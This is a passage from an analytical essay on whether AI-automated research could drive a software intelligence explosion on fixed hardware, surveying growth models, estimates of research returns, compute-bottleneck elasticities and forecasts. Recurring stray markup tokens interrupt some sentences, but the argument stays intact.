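| Davidson and colleagues, going beyond the brain | 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> | 8 to 16 |

The best-supported estimate of the limit is three to five orders of magnitude, because people who disagree strongly about nearly everything else arrive at that range. Their estimates are not fully independent, since they all rely on similar counts of synapses and signals. The limit would be only one to two orders if the brain performs around 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second, the top of Carlsmith's preferred range, and other methods could barely improve on it. The limit could also be that low if chips cannot use the brain's way of learning efficiently.

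The low ceiling is more plausible for the compute needed to run a model. A model that uses 17 billion parameters per token, like the Qwen model described earlier, needs about 3.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per second to write 100 tokens a second. That is below the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain, so comparing the two gives no reason to expect that a model of that quality will eventually run on thousands of times less compute.

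None of these comparisons shows that anyone can find the better methods. Carlsmith warns repeatedly that the right software may be very hard to create, and Yudkowsky allowed centuries for the gains he had in mind. If training efficiency kept improving by 3 to 10 times a year, developers would close a 10,000-fold gap in four to eight years. But they achieved those rates while their stock of chips was growing quickly, and comparisons with the brain don't show how fast they would progress without new chips.

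## Models in which AI improves its own software

People have done nearly all of the software research measured so far. If AI systems could do it instead, better software would let a company run more of them, or more capable ones, on the same chips, and they would improve the software further. Several groups have modelled this feedback to estimate how fast software could improve without more hardware.

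Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, estimates that a company with enough compute to train a leading model could then use that compute to run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it. With these copies working on AI software, progress would speed up at first, but it might slow down again as improvements became harder to find. Eth and Davidson call sustained acceleration on fixed hardware a software intelligence explosion.

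### When progress accelerates and when it slows

In Eth and Davidson's example, an AI system that does research writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months and progress is slowing. If it takes only three papers, they need a month and a half and progress is accelerating. If it takes exactly four, they need two months again and the pace is unchanged.

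In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden use a growth equation from economics to describe the same process. Leaving out constants that only set the units, it is

dS/dt = R<sup>λ</sup> S<sup>1−β</sup>, with R = L<sup>α</sup> C<sup>1−α</sup>

Here S is the level of software and R is the total research input, which combines cognitive labour L with experimental compute C. The exponent α is the weight of labour relative to compute. The parameter λ is less than 1 because people working on the same problem at once partly duplicate each other's work. The parameter β measures how much harder improvements become as software gets better.

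Once AI does all the research, L is proportional to S. With C fixed, the growth rate of software, (dS/dt)/S, is then proportional to S<sup>αλ−β</sup>. The ratio αλ/β is the returns to software research, r. As software improves, its growth rate rises if r is above 1, stays constant if r equals 1, which makes growth exponential, and falls if r is below 1.

In Eth and Davidson's version, which ignores duplicated work, each doubling of software takes 2<sup>1/r−1</sup> times as long as the one before. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last when r is 0.7, and 18% less time when r is 1.4.

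| Total software gain | Months at r = 0.7 | Months at r = 1 | Months at r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 | 9.9 | 5 | 3.5 |
| About 1,000 | 54 | 10 | 4.8 |
| About 1,000,000 | 1,097 | 20 | 5.5 |

At r = 1.4, the doubling times add up to 5.6 months, after which the equation gives infinitely good software. That can't happen, so r must fall before then. In the r = 0.7 column, progress slows down, but software still improves 32-fold in ten months.

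The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how sharply. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 23% faster, because some work is duplicated and the supply of compute is fixed. Under this assumption, a thousandfold gain takes about 15 months at r = 0.7 and 8 months at r = 1.4, a much smaller gap than without it.

### Estimating r from past research

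If research effort and software both grow at steady rates, r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of effort. Eth and Davidson rely mostly on Epoch AI's analysis of image recognition from 2012 to 2022, which measured effort by the number of researchers in the field. Training efficiency doubled about every nine months, and the estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4.

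Epoch AI's central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently AI systems learn from practice, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. Eth and Davidson consider these fields less relevant to leading AI systems than image recognition.

They also estimate r for algorithms in general, using the median improvement of 28% a year from Sherry and Thompson's survey. US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, so r would be about 4. They rightly put little trust in this figure. Most programmers don't look for new algorithms, and the 28% applies only to problems with a billion items. For a thousand items, the median improvement was 6% a year, which would make r slightly less than 1.

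The image recognition estimates measure gains in training efficiency, but the feedback loop depends on how much research the AI systems can do, which may grow faster or more slowly than training efficiency. Eth and Davidson argue that it grows faster, because better training also produces more capable models and because developers can add further techniques after training. Their best guess for r is therefore 1 to 4.

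Eth and Davidson themselves raise the most serious criticism, which is that all these data come from years when compute was growing. Researchers had more chips for experiments each year and could look for methods that worked only at sizes nobody had tried before. Some of the progress credited to additional researchers may have come from additional hardware. For fixed hardware, Eth and Davidson reduce their estimate to between 0.5 and 2, a range that allows both acceleration and slowing.

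Davidson and Houlden make these adjustments one at a time.

| Step | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Techniques applied after the main training | 4 |
| No growth in compute for experiments | 3 |
| No growth in the scale of available hardware | 1.7 |
| Easier improvements already found by about 2030 | 1.2 |

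Only some of these steps are based on data. The fall from 3 to 1.7 comes from comparing two measurements of image recognition. Epoch AI's method gave a doubling time of 9 months, while OpenAI's, which kept the target at AlexNet's performance, gave 16 months. The fall from 4 to 3 is a judgement. If the lack of new compute halved r at that step instead of reducing it by a quarter, the final estimate would be 0.8 and progress would slow.

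The first increase, from 1.4 to 2.8, matters even more, because without it the final estimate would be 0.6. Davidson and Houlden assume that training a model with twice the effective compute is as useful for research as doubling the number of copies twice. They base this on small machine learning experiments, which suggest 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. The increase also relies on the exchange of quality for quantity that Tadepalli objects to.

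As a check, they estimate r only from reductions in the compute needed to run AI, with no gain in ability, and get 1 to 2. Including the last three steps in the table, which this estimate omits, would reduce it to between 0.3 and 0.6. An explosion on fixed hardware therefore seems to require the AIs doing the research to become more capable as well as more numerous.

### Simulating an explosion on fixed hardware

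Davidson and Houlden start their simulation when AI can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast. Cognitive labour then increases 900-fold, but research speeds up much less because compute stays the same. With the median exponents, the additional copies speed up progress by a factor of 2.8 and the faster thinking by 5.5, for a combined factor of about 15. Estimates based on surveys of AI researchers range from 10 to 28. Davidson and Houlden choose lower values, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements.

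| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Remaining room, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings of pace per doubling of researchers | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The program draws values from these ranges many times and calculates the outcome each time. It reduces r by the same amount with each doubling of software, so r reaches zero at the limit.

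Davidson and Houlden measure the results in years of overall AI progress. One such year equals a tenfold increase in effective compute, or two years of progress from software alone. Their simulations give a 57% chance that at least three years of progress happen within one year, and an 18% chance of at least ten. The chances of the same progress within four months are 41% and 12%. They round the one-year figures to 60% and 20% and warn readers not to trust the exact numbers.

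Each new model can take months to train, which could slow progress, but Eth and Davidson argue that developers can use part of any efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, after a 30-fold improvement in efficiency, a company could train a model in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. When Davidson and Houlden add this trade-off to the simulation, the results barely change.

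Starting the simulation earlier has a larger effect. If AI gradually speeds up research before it can do all of the work, the chance of ten years of progress within one year rises to 32%. This version also assumes a higher r and more room for improvement, because less software progress has happened by the starting point.

### The same model with less room

In every simulation, software can improve by at least six orders of magnitude before reaching its limit. Comparisons with the brain best support a limit of three to five orders, and the estimate associated with Kurzweil is only one or two. Davidson and Houlden count one or two orders as one or two years of progress, so if that were the limit, software could never deliver three years of progress, however high r was.

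The table below uses the paper's median values for everything except the room left for software to improve. Software had been doubling every three months in the paper's units, so an eightfold speed-up shortens the first doubling to about 11 days.

| Remaining room | Years of progress after 4 months | Years of progress after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 order of magnitude | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 orders | 1.3 | 1.9 |
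| 4 orders | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 11 orders | 1.6 | 4.4 |

The amount of room left for software improvement makes little difference in the first few months but a large one by the end of the year. Someone watching a company in those early months could not easily tell whether it was about to run out of improvements or had another ten orders of magnitude left.

These results assume that r declines steadily, which Davidson and Houlden say could be badly wrong in either direction. Returns might fall sharply while the limit is still far away, for example if the remaining improvements required enormous experiments, or they might stay high until software was within a factor of ten of its limit. Past data can't settle this, because nobody has observed AI software close to a limit. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that an explosion would last more than one order of magnitude, which would put the outcome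 in the first row of the table.

### Greenblatt's even odds

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimates about a 50% chance that a "software-only singularity" is feasible. He uses the term for an acceleration that raises effective compute more than 500-fold above the existing trend, equivalent to roughly five years of algorithmic progress at recent rates. His definition allows companies to buy more hardware at the same time, as long as the acceleration doesn't depend on it.

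He estimates that algorithms for language models have improved by a factor of 3 to 4 a year, while hardware has grown by a factor of 4 and research labour by a factor of 1.6, after allowing for duplicated work and less experienced staff. He also guesses that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work 2.5 times more slowly, which gives compute a weight of 0.4 and labour a weight of 0.6.

With these weights, total research input has grown about 2.3-fold a year. If algorithms improved 3.5-fold a year, efficiency doubled 1.5 times for each doubling of total input. On fixed hardware only labour can grow, so r is 0.6 times 1.5, or 0.9. Greenblatt's first calculation favoured an explosion, but he later acknowledged an error in it.

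An r of 0.9 would mean that progress just barely slows. But Greenblatt, like Davidson, came to think that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency is worth about two doublings of research labour, which raises r to 1.8. Even odds seem reasonable when one poorly measured conversion factor can determine whether progress slows or accelerates.

### A threshold that companies could measure

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask how much more research a company gets done when its AI models become slightly more capable, so they don't have to convert capability into a number of copies. Progress on fixed inputs accelerates if the product of three quantities is greater than 1: the return to research, the increase in research effort from better AI, and the increase in AI capability from better algorithms.

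*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar threshold, which a system crosses when gains in research productivity outweigh the rising difficulty of research. AI does not have to reach any particular level of intelligence to cross it.

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which grew out of the scale Ho and colleagues built in 2025. They estimate the third quantity at about 6.5, based on existing models. The threshold is therefore 1/6.5, so each additional point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15%.

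When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI saved engineers any time. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic staff later reported that AI had made them four times as productive. That is a 9% productivity gain per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, and conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but is getting stronger.

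The effect may already be stronger than the average suggests. If all of the fourfold gain came in the last eight points, the gain would be 19% per point, above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain, because the return to research was again estimated from years when companies kept adding chips. If that return were 0.7 on fixed hardware, each point would have to raise research effort by 22% to reach the threshold.

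An acceleration could begin and then stop if AI can improve only some parts of the software. Suppose two necessary steps each use half of the training compute, and AI makes one of them a thousand times more efficient. Training as a whole becomes only about twice as efficient, and progress stalls until AI can improve the other step. The acceleration could also stop if AI becomes excellent at research tasks with easily checked results but improves much less at everything else, or if there is too little data or too little compute for training, experiments or running AI researchers.

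In a note about the paper for METR, two of the nine economists, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, write that they do not find the evidence for any of these obstacles overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They do not predict one, however, and they estimate that the feedback is below the threshold.

Software progress could also stall if the benefit of better algorithms depends on the scale of training. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms help until A reaches T, and after that they make no difference without more chips. In this case, even perfect AI researchers would soon run out of useful improvements to make on fixed hardware.

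They also suggest why the real world may be less restrictive. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because companies kept making the runs larger. If compute stopped growing, people or AI systems would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of what they had, though nobody knows how many such methods exist.

### Forecasts that include new chips

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, has twice changed its view of how much AI speeds up research. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the group expected AI to speed up research less before then. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecasts much earlier again.

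They now expect that sometime in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, there will be AI researchers that a company would prefer to the best human team in the world. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. The main reason is METR's investigation of Anthropic, from which they calculate that AI has already sped progress up by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this was below 4% even in their most aggressive model-based forecast.

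*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that the project's model expresses the requirement for automated coding in effective compute. More chips and better software both raise effective compute, so either brings the forecast date closer. A date of 2027 therefore does not show that better software could meet the requirement without more chips.

Because compute is limited, the 1.7-fold acceleration is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive, as Lifland and colleagues stress. With median values in Davidson and Houlden's equation, a company would need about six times as many equally good researchers to speed up progress that much without more compute.

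If such an acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives superintelligence within a year. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) is more cautious. Davidson now thinks more capable AI adds much more research labour than he had expected, but he has only slightly raised his estimate of what that labour can achieve without more compute. Limited compute could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, and many of the best algorithms may work only in training runs larger than fixed hardware allows, so he thinks it "could still go either way".

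## Whether research stalls without more compute for experiments

The growth equation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* multiplies cognitive labour by experimental compute, each raised to a fixed power. Under that assumption, a company with a fixed stock of chips can reach any pace of research by adding enough AI researchers. People who think hardware determines the pace reject this assumption.

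People who expect research to stall argue that machine learning is an experimental science, in which nobody can tell whether a new training method works without testing it. Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 tests a month. A million AI researchers would choose better tests than a hundred people would and learn more from each one, but they would still get only 100 results a month. Once the tests are as good as they can be, more thinking adds nothing. If each improvement also takes more tests to find than the last, progress then slows.

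### A production function with a ceiling

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. For AI research, it is

R = [αL<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − α)C<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>

Here R is the pace of software progress, L is cognitive labour and C is compute for experiments, each scaled so that today's level is 1. The weight α is how much labour matters relative to compute at the start. ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is 1, either input can fully replace the other. As ρ approaches 0, the formula approaches L<sup>α</sup>C<sup>1−α</sup>, the form used in the growth equation.

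A negative ρ limits how fast research can go, however much labour is added. As labour grows, L<sup>ρ</sup> shrinks towards zero, leaving only the compute term, and R approaches (1 − α)<sup>1/ρ</sup> × C. With equal weights and today's compute, this limit is 2<sup>−1/ρ</sup> times today's pace. For ρ = −0.2, it is 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32 times.

| ρ | Elasticity | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 100,000 times | With unlimited labour |
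|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no ceiling |

The last four rows differ very little with ten times the labour, so a company that had only modestly increased its research labour could not easily tell whether its ceiling was 6 or 1,000.

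The ceiling also depends heavily on the weight given to each input. Cunningham and colleagues explain that if a company minimises its costs, an input's share of spending indicates its weight, and they cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. For ρ = −0.2, giving compute a weight of two-thirds lowers the ceiling from 32 to less than 8, while Ryan Greenblatt's guess of 0.4 raises it from 32 to almost 100.

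### An elasticity borrowed from factories

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue for a low limit on software gains in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They accept that if researchers' effort were the only input, AI could have a roughly even chance of setting off a self-sustaining acceleration in its own software. But they think research also needs data from experiments, and that the two inputs probably complement each other.

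They point out that AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress of the kinds of software they have studied, each increasing by a factor of about 3 to 4 a year. This suggests that experiments matter but, as they acknowledge, does not show whether extra researchers could substitute for experiments.

Erdil and Barnett use a figure from US manufacturing, where the economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimated an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital. This means that if wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines, factories end up with about 7% more machines per worker. Erdil and Barnett write that this elasticity would make any software-only singularity "fizzle out after less than an order of magnitude" of improvement in efficiency.

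They don't show the calculation, and that result doesn't follow from the ceiling alone, which limits how fast software can improve but not the total improvement. An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.43 and a ceiling of about 5. If efficiency now triples every year, progress at five times that pace would multiply it by more than 200 each year for as long as the pace lasted.

Their conclusion makes more sense if "fizzle out" means "stop accelerating". With equal weights, 1% more labour at first adds 0.5% to research. After labour has grown fivefold, another 1% adds only 0.33%, because compute has become scarcer relative to labour. Suppose the returns to software research, r, are 3, with labour and compute counted together as the input. If labour grows in line with software efficiency, the acceleration ends after a fivefold improvement. For the acceleration to last through a 170-fold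 improvement, r would have to be 10, far above the estimates for AI.

Software would keep improving after the acceleration ended, but more and more slowly. The table shows how long gains would take if a company had unlimited labour from the first day and efficiency had been improving threefold a year before that. The estimates don't account for researchers duplicating each other's work.

| Ceiling on pace | Tenfold gain, r = 1 | Hundredfold gain, r = 1 | Tenfold gain, r = 2 | Hundredfold gain, r = 2 |
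|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (extra labour adds nothing) | 8 years | 90 years | 4 years | 16 years |
| 5 (the manufacturing figure) | 20 months | 18 years | 9 months | 3.3 years |
| 32 | 3 months | 2.8 years | 6 weeks | 6 months |

On Erdil and Barnett's figure, the first tenfold gain comes fairly quickly, and the second may take anywhere from a few years to nearly two decades. That is too slow for an explosion, but large gains on fixed hardware are still possible over time.

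Erdil and Barnett's elasticity figure is the weak point in their argument. It comes from manufacturing, which they chose as one example, and they say they know of no good estimate for AI research. They concede that the elasticity in AI research could be 1 or more, but they think comparison with other industries makes this unlikely. They also observe that software libraries and AI coding tools had already automated parts of research without dramatically accelerating it. This argument is weaker now than it was in early 2025, because the AI Futures Project calculates that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7.

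### Davidson's doubts about the formula

Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he calls a rough research note. He reports that economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings of about 2 to 100. He thinks ρ for AI research is higher than most of these estimates.

One objection is that economists estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two. An explosion would change that ratio by several orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range. This is a good reason to distrust a ceiling of 5, but it doesn't support a ceiling of 500 instead, because the formula could just as well be too optimistic at such ratios.

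AI's history gives a better reason to doubt the low ceilings. The formula is symmetric in its two inputs, so a shortage of labour should also slow research. The compute used in the largest training runs grew about a millionfold between 2014 and 2023. Suppose research compute grew as much and research labour grew a hundredfold. If the weights were equal in 2014 and ρ was −0.4, doubling research compute in 2023 would have sped up research by only 1.5%. Companies would then have had little reason to buy more chips for experiments, but they bought many.

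Davidson also notes that estimates of ρ over longer periods tend to be closer to zero. The economist Chad Jones has suggested this is because firms need time to invent production methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. But they would also need to run experiments to test whether a new way of doing research works.

In the same passage he argues that labour can in principle replace compute completely, since enough AI researchers could do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. He calls this a toy example, and it fails on fixed hardware because the AI researchers also run on chips and would use far more computation to imitate an experiment than running it would.

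Davidson's point about the quality of researchers is stronger. Factory data show what happens when a firm adds workers, but automated researchers would also become smarter and think faster. He cites a survey of eight human AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would progress six times as fast if every researcher were as good as a company's best employee rather than its median one. If that is right, a difference within the normal range of human ability would speed up progress about as much as the formula allows for unlimited labour at ρ = −0.4.

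Eight guesses are thin evidence, but there is a clear reason why the ceiling might not limit gains from ability. A researcher who picks experiments twice as well learns as much from 100 chips as a colleague does from 200. In the formula, this has the same effect as doubling compute, which doubles the ceiling. The benefit ends once researchers choose experiments as well as possible, and we don't know how far today's researchers are from that point.

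Davidson also finds the low ceilings implausible in their own right. He asks how much faster algorithms would improve if trillions of maximally capable AI researchers arrived today. They could optimise every part of the software, stop failing experiments early, run smaller ones and come up with much better ideas. He thinks a ceiling below 10 is implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so he puts ρ most likely between −0.2 and 0. This is a judgement informed by conversations with AI researchers, and he accepts that a sceptic could say the maximum speed really is low.

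Finally, he argues that AI has several routes to improvement and needs only one that does not require large experiments. For example, developers might build better tools around existing models, or use a model's output to train the next one. However, the gains from a route that needs little compute may also run out quickly. Developers can test faster code for a given chip on very few chips, but the chip's limits soon end the gains.

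### Cheaper experiments and near-frontier experiments

Davidson's most important reply is that research needs experiments, and compute is only a way to run them. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Labour and experiments then both grow as software improves, so the ceiling no longer applies, because it assumes that one input stays fixed.

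A sceptic can answer that experiments on models of a fixed ability soon stop being useful, so progress depends on the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning those close in size to the company's largest training runs. In Davidson's example, each experiment uses 1% of the company's compute, so the company can run 100 at a time, however good its algorithms are. Better algorithms make each experiment more informative about capable models, but they make the frontier model more capable by the same factor.

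Davidson makes two points against this. First, researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use an ever smaller fraction of their company's compute. Second, he writes that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen considerably. If such experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it has not.

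Cunningham and colleagues collect figures that fit his description. They put growth in total AI chip capacity at about 3.3-fold a year and growth in training compute at 4- to 5-fold. At those rates, the number of frontier-sized runs the world's chips could support falls by roughly a quarter each year.

The historical argument is less decisive than it looks, though. The number of researchers rose quickly over the same years, which may have made up for the drop in near-frontier experiments. The worldwide count of these experiments also differs from the count at a single company. A company can run as many as before if its total compute grows as fast as its largest training run, and the leading companies may have come close to that by taking a growing share of the world's chips.

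Small experiments are a better guide to large runs for some methods than for others. Muon, the optimiser from the NanoGPT speedrun, worked in trials of a few minutes and also in very large models. Researchers can also detect the transformer's better scaling exponent in small runs, as long as they train at several sizes and compare the slopes. But a small error in a slope becomes a large one when extrapolated over many orders of magnitude, which is why Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for large runs is so uncertain. Reinforcement learning may be even harder to test with little compute, because it needs a model that sometimes succeeds.

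Fixing the hardware also weakens the near-frontier argument. In the past, each increase in the size of training runs meant that the relevant experiments needed more compute. If a company's chips stay the same, its largest run stops growing, and so does the compute needed for an experiment at 1% of that size. The company could also stop trying to make its best model more capable and instead try to train an equally good one with less compute. If it succeeded with a tenth of the compute, near-frontier experiments at that level of ability would also need a tenth as much. Its AI researchers would take less compute to run, so it could run more of them, although they would not be smarter.

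### Davidson's estimate of 10 to 40 percent

Davidson concludes that a compute shortage probably would not stop an intelligence explosion early on but could well stop it after a few orders of magnitude. He thinks the predicted pace differs little for values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. With equal weights, though, 1,000 times the labour already gives 10 times today's pace for ρ = −0.2 and 32 times for ρ = 0, a threefold difference.

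He gives a 10 to 40% chance that a software intelligence explosion happens despite compute bottlenecks. He defines such an explosion as an increase of at least five orders of magnitude in effective training compute in less than a year, without needing more hardware.

This definition of an explosion is very demanding because it requires five orders of magnitude of improvement in one year. At a threefold gain a year, that much improvement takes about ten and a half years, so software would have to improve more than ten times as fast, on average, for the whole year. The manufacturing elasticity rules this out even if ideas never get harder to find. At the faster rate of tenfold a year that Epoch AI estimates, the average pace would have to be five times as high, which is right at the limit this elasticity allows. Comparisons with the human brain best support a total of three to five orders of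 magnitude of remaining improvement, so such an explosion might use up all of it. The chance of a smaller acceleration, such as a hundredfold gain in a year, must be higher than the 10 to 40% given for an explosion.

### What four companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to replace the figure from factories with one from AI companies. They collected 27 yearly observations, covering DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023.

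Their method uses the large fall in chip prices relative to researchers' pay. The more easily compute can replace labour, the more companies should respond by increasing their compute per employee. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company that doubles its compute per employee has an elasticity of 1, and one that changes nothing has an elasticity of 0.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute in two ways. When they measured compute directly, the elasticity was 2.58, so a doubling of wages relative to the price of compute goes with about six times as much compute per employee. Labour and compute would then be strong substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not put a ceiling on research. When they instead used the number of experiments as large as the company's frontier training runs, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative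 value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would not speed up progress at all.

The same behaviour can produce both results. Suppose the price of compute falls tenfold while wages and staff stay the same, and the company responds by using a hundred times as much compute for each training run and for research overall. Compute per employee has risen a hundredfold in response to a tenfold change in relative prices, so the first method gives an elasticity of 2. But a full-size experiment now uses a hundred times as much compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much. The company still runs as many of these experiments per employee as before and has not replaced them with labour, so the second method gives an elasticity of 0.

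The choice between the two therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, which the spending data cannot show. Whitfill and Wu see advantages in each. The first has better data, but if it were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, and the answer changed completely.

Both estimates rest on a very rough measure of research compute. Whitfill and Wu had a single figure, from a report in the news outlet The Information that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year, so in their data every company could always run an experiment exactly a third the size of a frontier training run. Because they calculated research compute from training compute and then used training compute to help explain it, part of the second method's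 close fit results from how they calculated the data. They warn that this second estimate in particular "could be badly wrong" if the real ratio has changed.

Later evidence suggests that the ratio was far off for 2024 itself. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. By that estimate, the company could have run nine full-size experiments, 27 times as many as Whitfill and Wu assumed. The two figures may be based on different definitions of "training". An error in the ratio would affect the estimated elasticities only if it changed from year to year.

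The other data also have problems. Employee numbers include people who don't do research, and Whitfill and Wu pieced together many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites. They also treat all labour as equally skilled, so their estimates don't account for Davidson's smarter researchers.

In one robustness check, Whitfill and Wu also count algorithmic progress as a fall in the price of compute, since better algorithms let a company do more with each chip. The first method then gives an elasticity of 0.89 instead of 2.58. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but an elasticity below 1 would make labour and compute complements, which reverses the conclusion. The standard error is about 0.1, so the estimate is also compatible with an elasticity of exactly 1.

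An elasticity of 0.89 corresponds to a ρ of −0.12 and, with equal weights, a ceiling of around 300, which is within the range Davidson considered most likely. The ceiling would also rise over time, because the input in this check is compute multiplied by software efficiency, which keeps growing on fixed hardware. The 0.89 estimate is therefore the most useful of these estimates for anyone who thinks small experiments are enough. The near-zero estimate hardly changes in the same check, because better algorithms make experiments and frontier training runs more efficient by the same factor.

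Whitfill and Wu conclude that if the elasticity is below 1, explosive growth (growth whose rate rises without limit) is possible only if it would also happen with a constant number of human researchers, which they find fairly implausible. In their model, algorithms keep improving even when a lack of compute caps the research effort, so a low elasticity still allows a large one-time increase in pace and large gains over a longer period.

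### Work from 2026

Nobody has produced a clearly better estimate since. Cunningham and colleagues call the 2025 findings inconclusive and say it is still unclear whether research needs more experimental compute as training compute grows. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) argues that the debate relies on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise.

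Tadepalli still borrows his elasticity from models of the wider economy, with a baseline of 0.61 and a range from 0 to 0.83. He uses it to represent how far progress on research tasks that AI can do makes up for a lack of progress on tasks that only people can do. If it applied instead to labour and experimental compute, with equal weights, the baseline would imply a ceiling of about 3 and the range would imply ceilings from 1 to about 32. An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations, and uncertainty about the elasticity alone accounts for only 2% of the uncertainty in that result. His model leaves out compute for experiments, so the 49% applies only if experiments don't hold research back.

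Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, find the evidence on compute mixed. Their co-authors include Davidson, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They write that, on the limited data available, software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow, but they do not know whether experiments need this. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works in ever larger models, but they can already extrapolate to some extent from very small runs, and further research could improve those extrapolations.

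This disagreement is narrower than the 2025 one between Davidson on one side and Erdil and Barnett on the other, and AI companies could test who is right. Cunningham and colleagues propose that a company give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute and compare their progress. The company could save money by varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.

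## What has been observed at AI companies

Until a company runs such an experiment, the evidence must come from research done for other reasons. We can look at how much compute researchers used to discover the methods in existing models, how well developers with fewer chips have done, and how much faster one company has improved its models since AI began to help with its research. In all these cases, the researchers' stock of chips was growing.

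### The compute behind 36 innovations

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 pre-training methods used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each method, Barnett added up the compute used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, including ablations. He also recorded the speed of the researchers' hardware in TFLOP/s, or trillions of operations per second. An H100 runs at about 1,000 TFLOP/s.

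Some of the best-known methods took very little compute. The last column of the table shows how long eight H100s running at full speed would need to repeat the published experiments.

| Method | FLOP used | Hardware, TFLOP/s | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way of dividing text into tokens | 9 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 23 | 19 minutes |
| AdamW optimiser | 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> | not given | 37 minutes |
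| Transformer | 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 85 | 1.4 hours |
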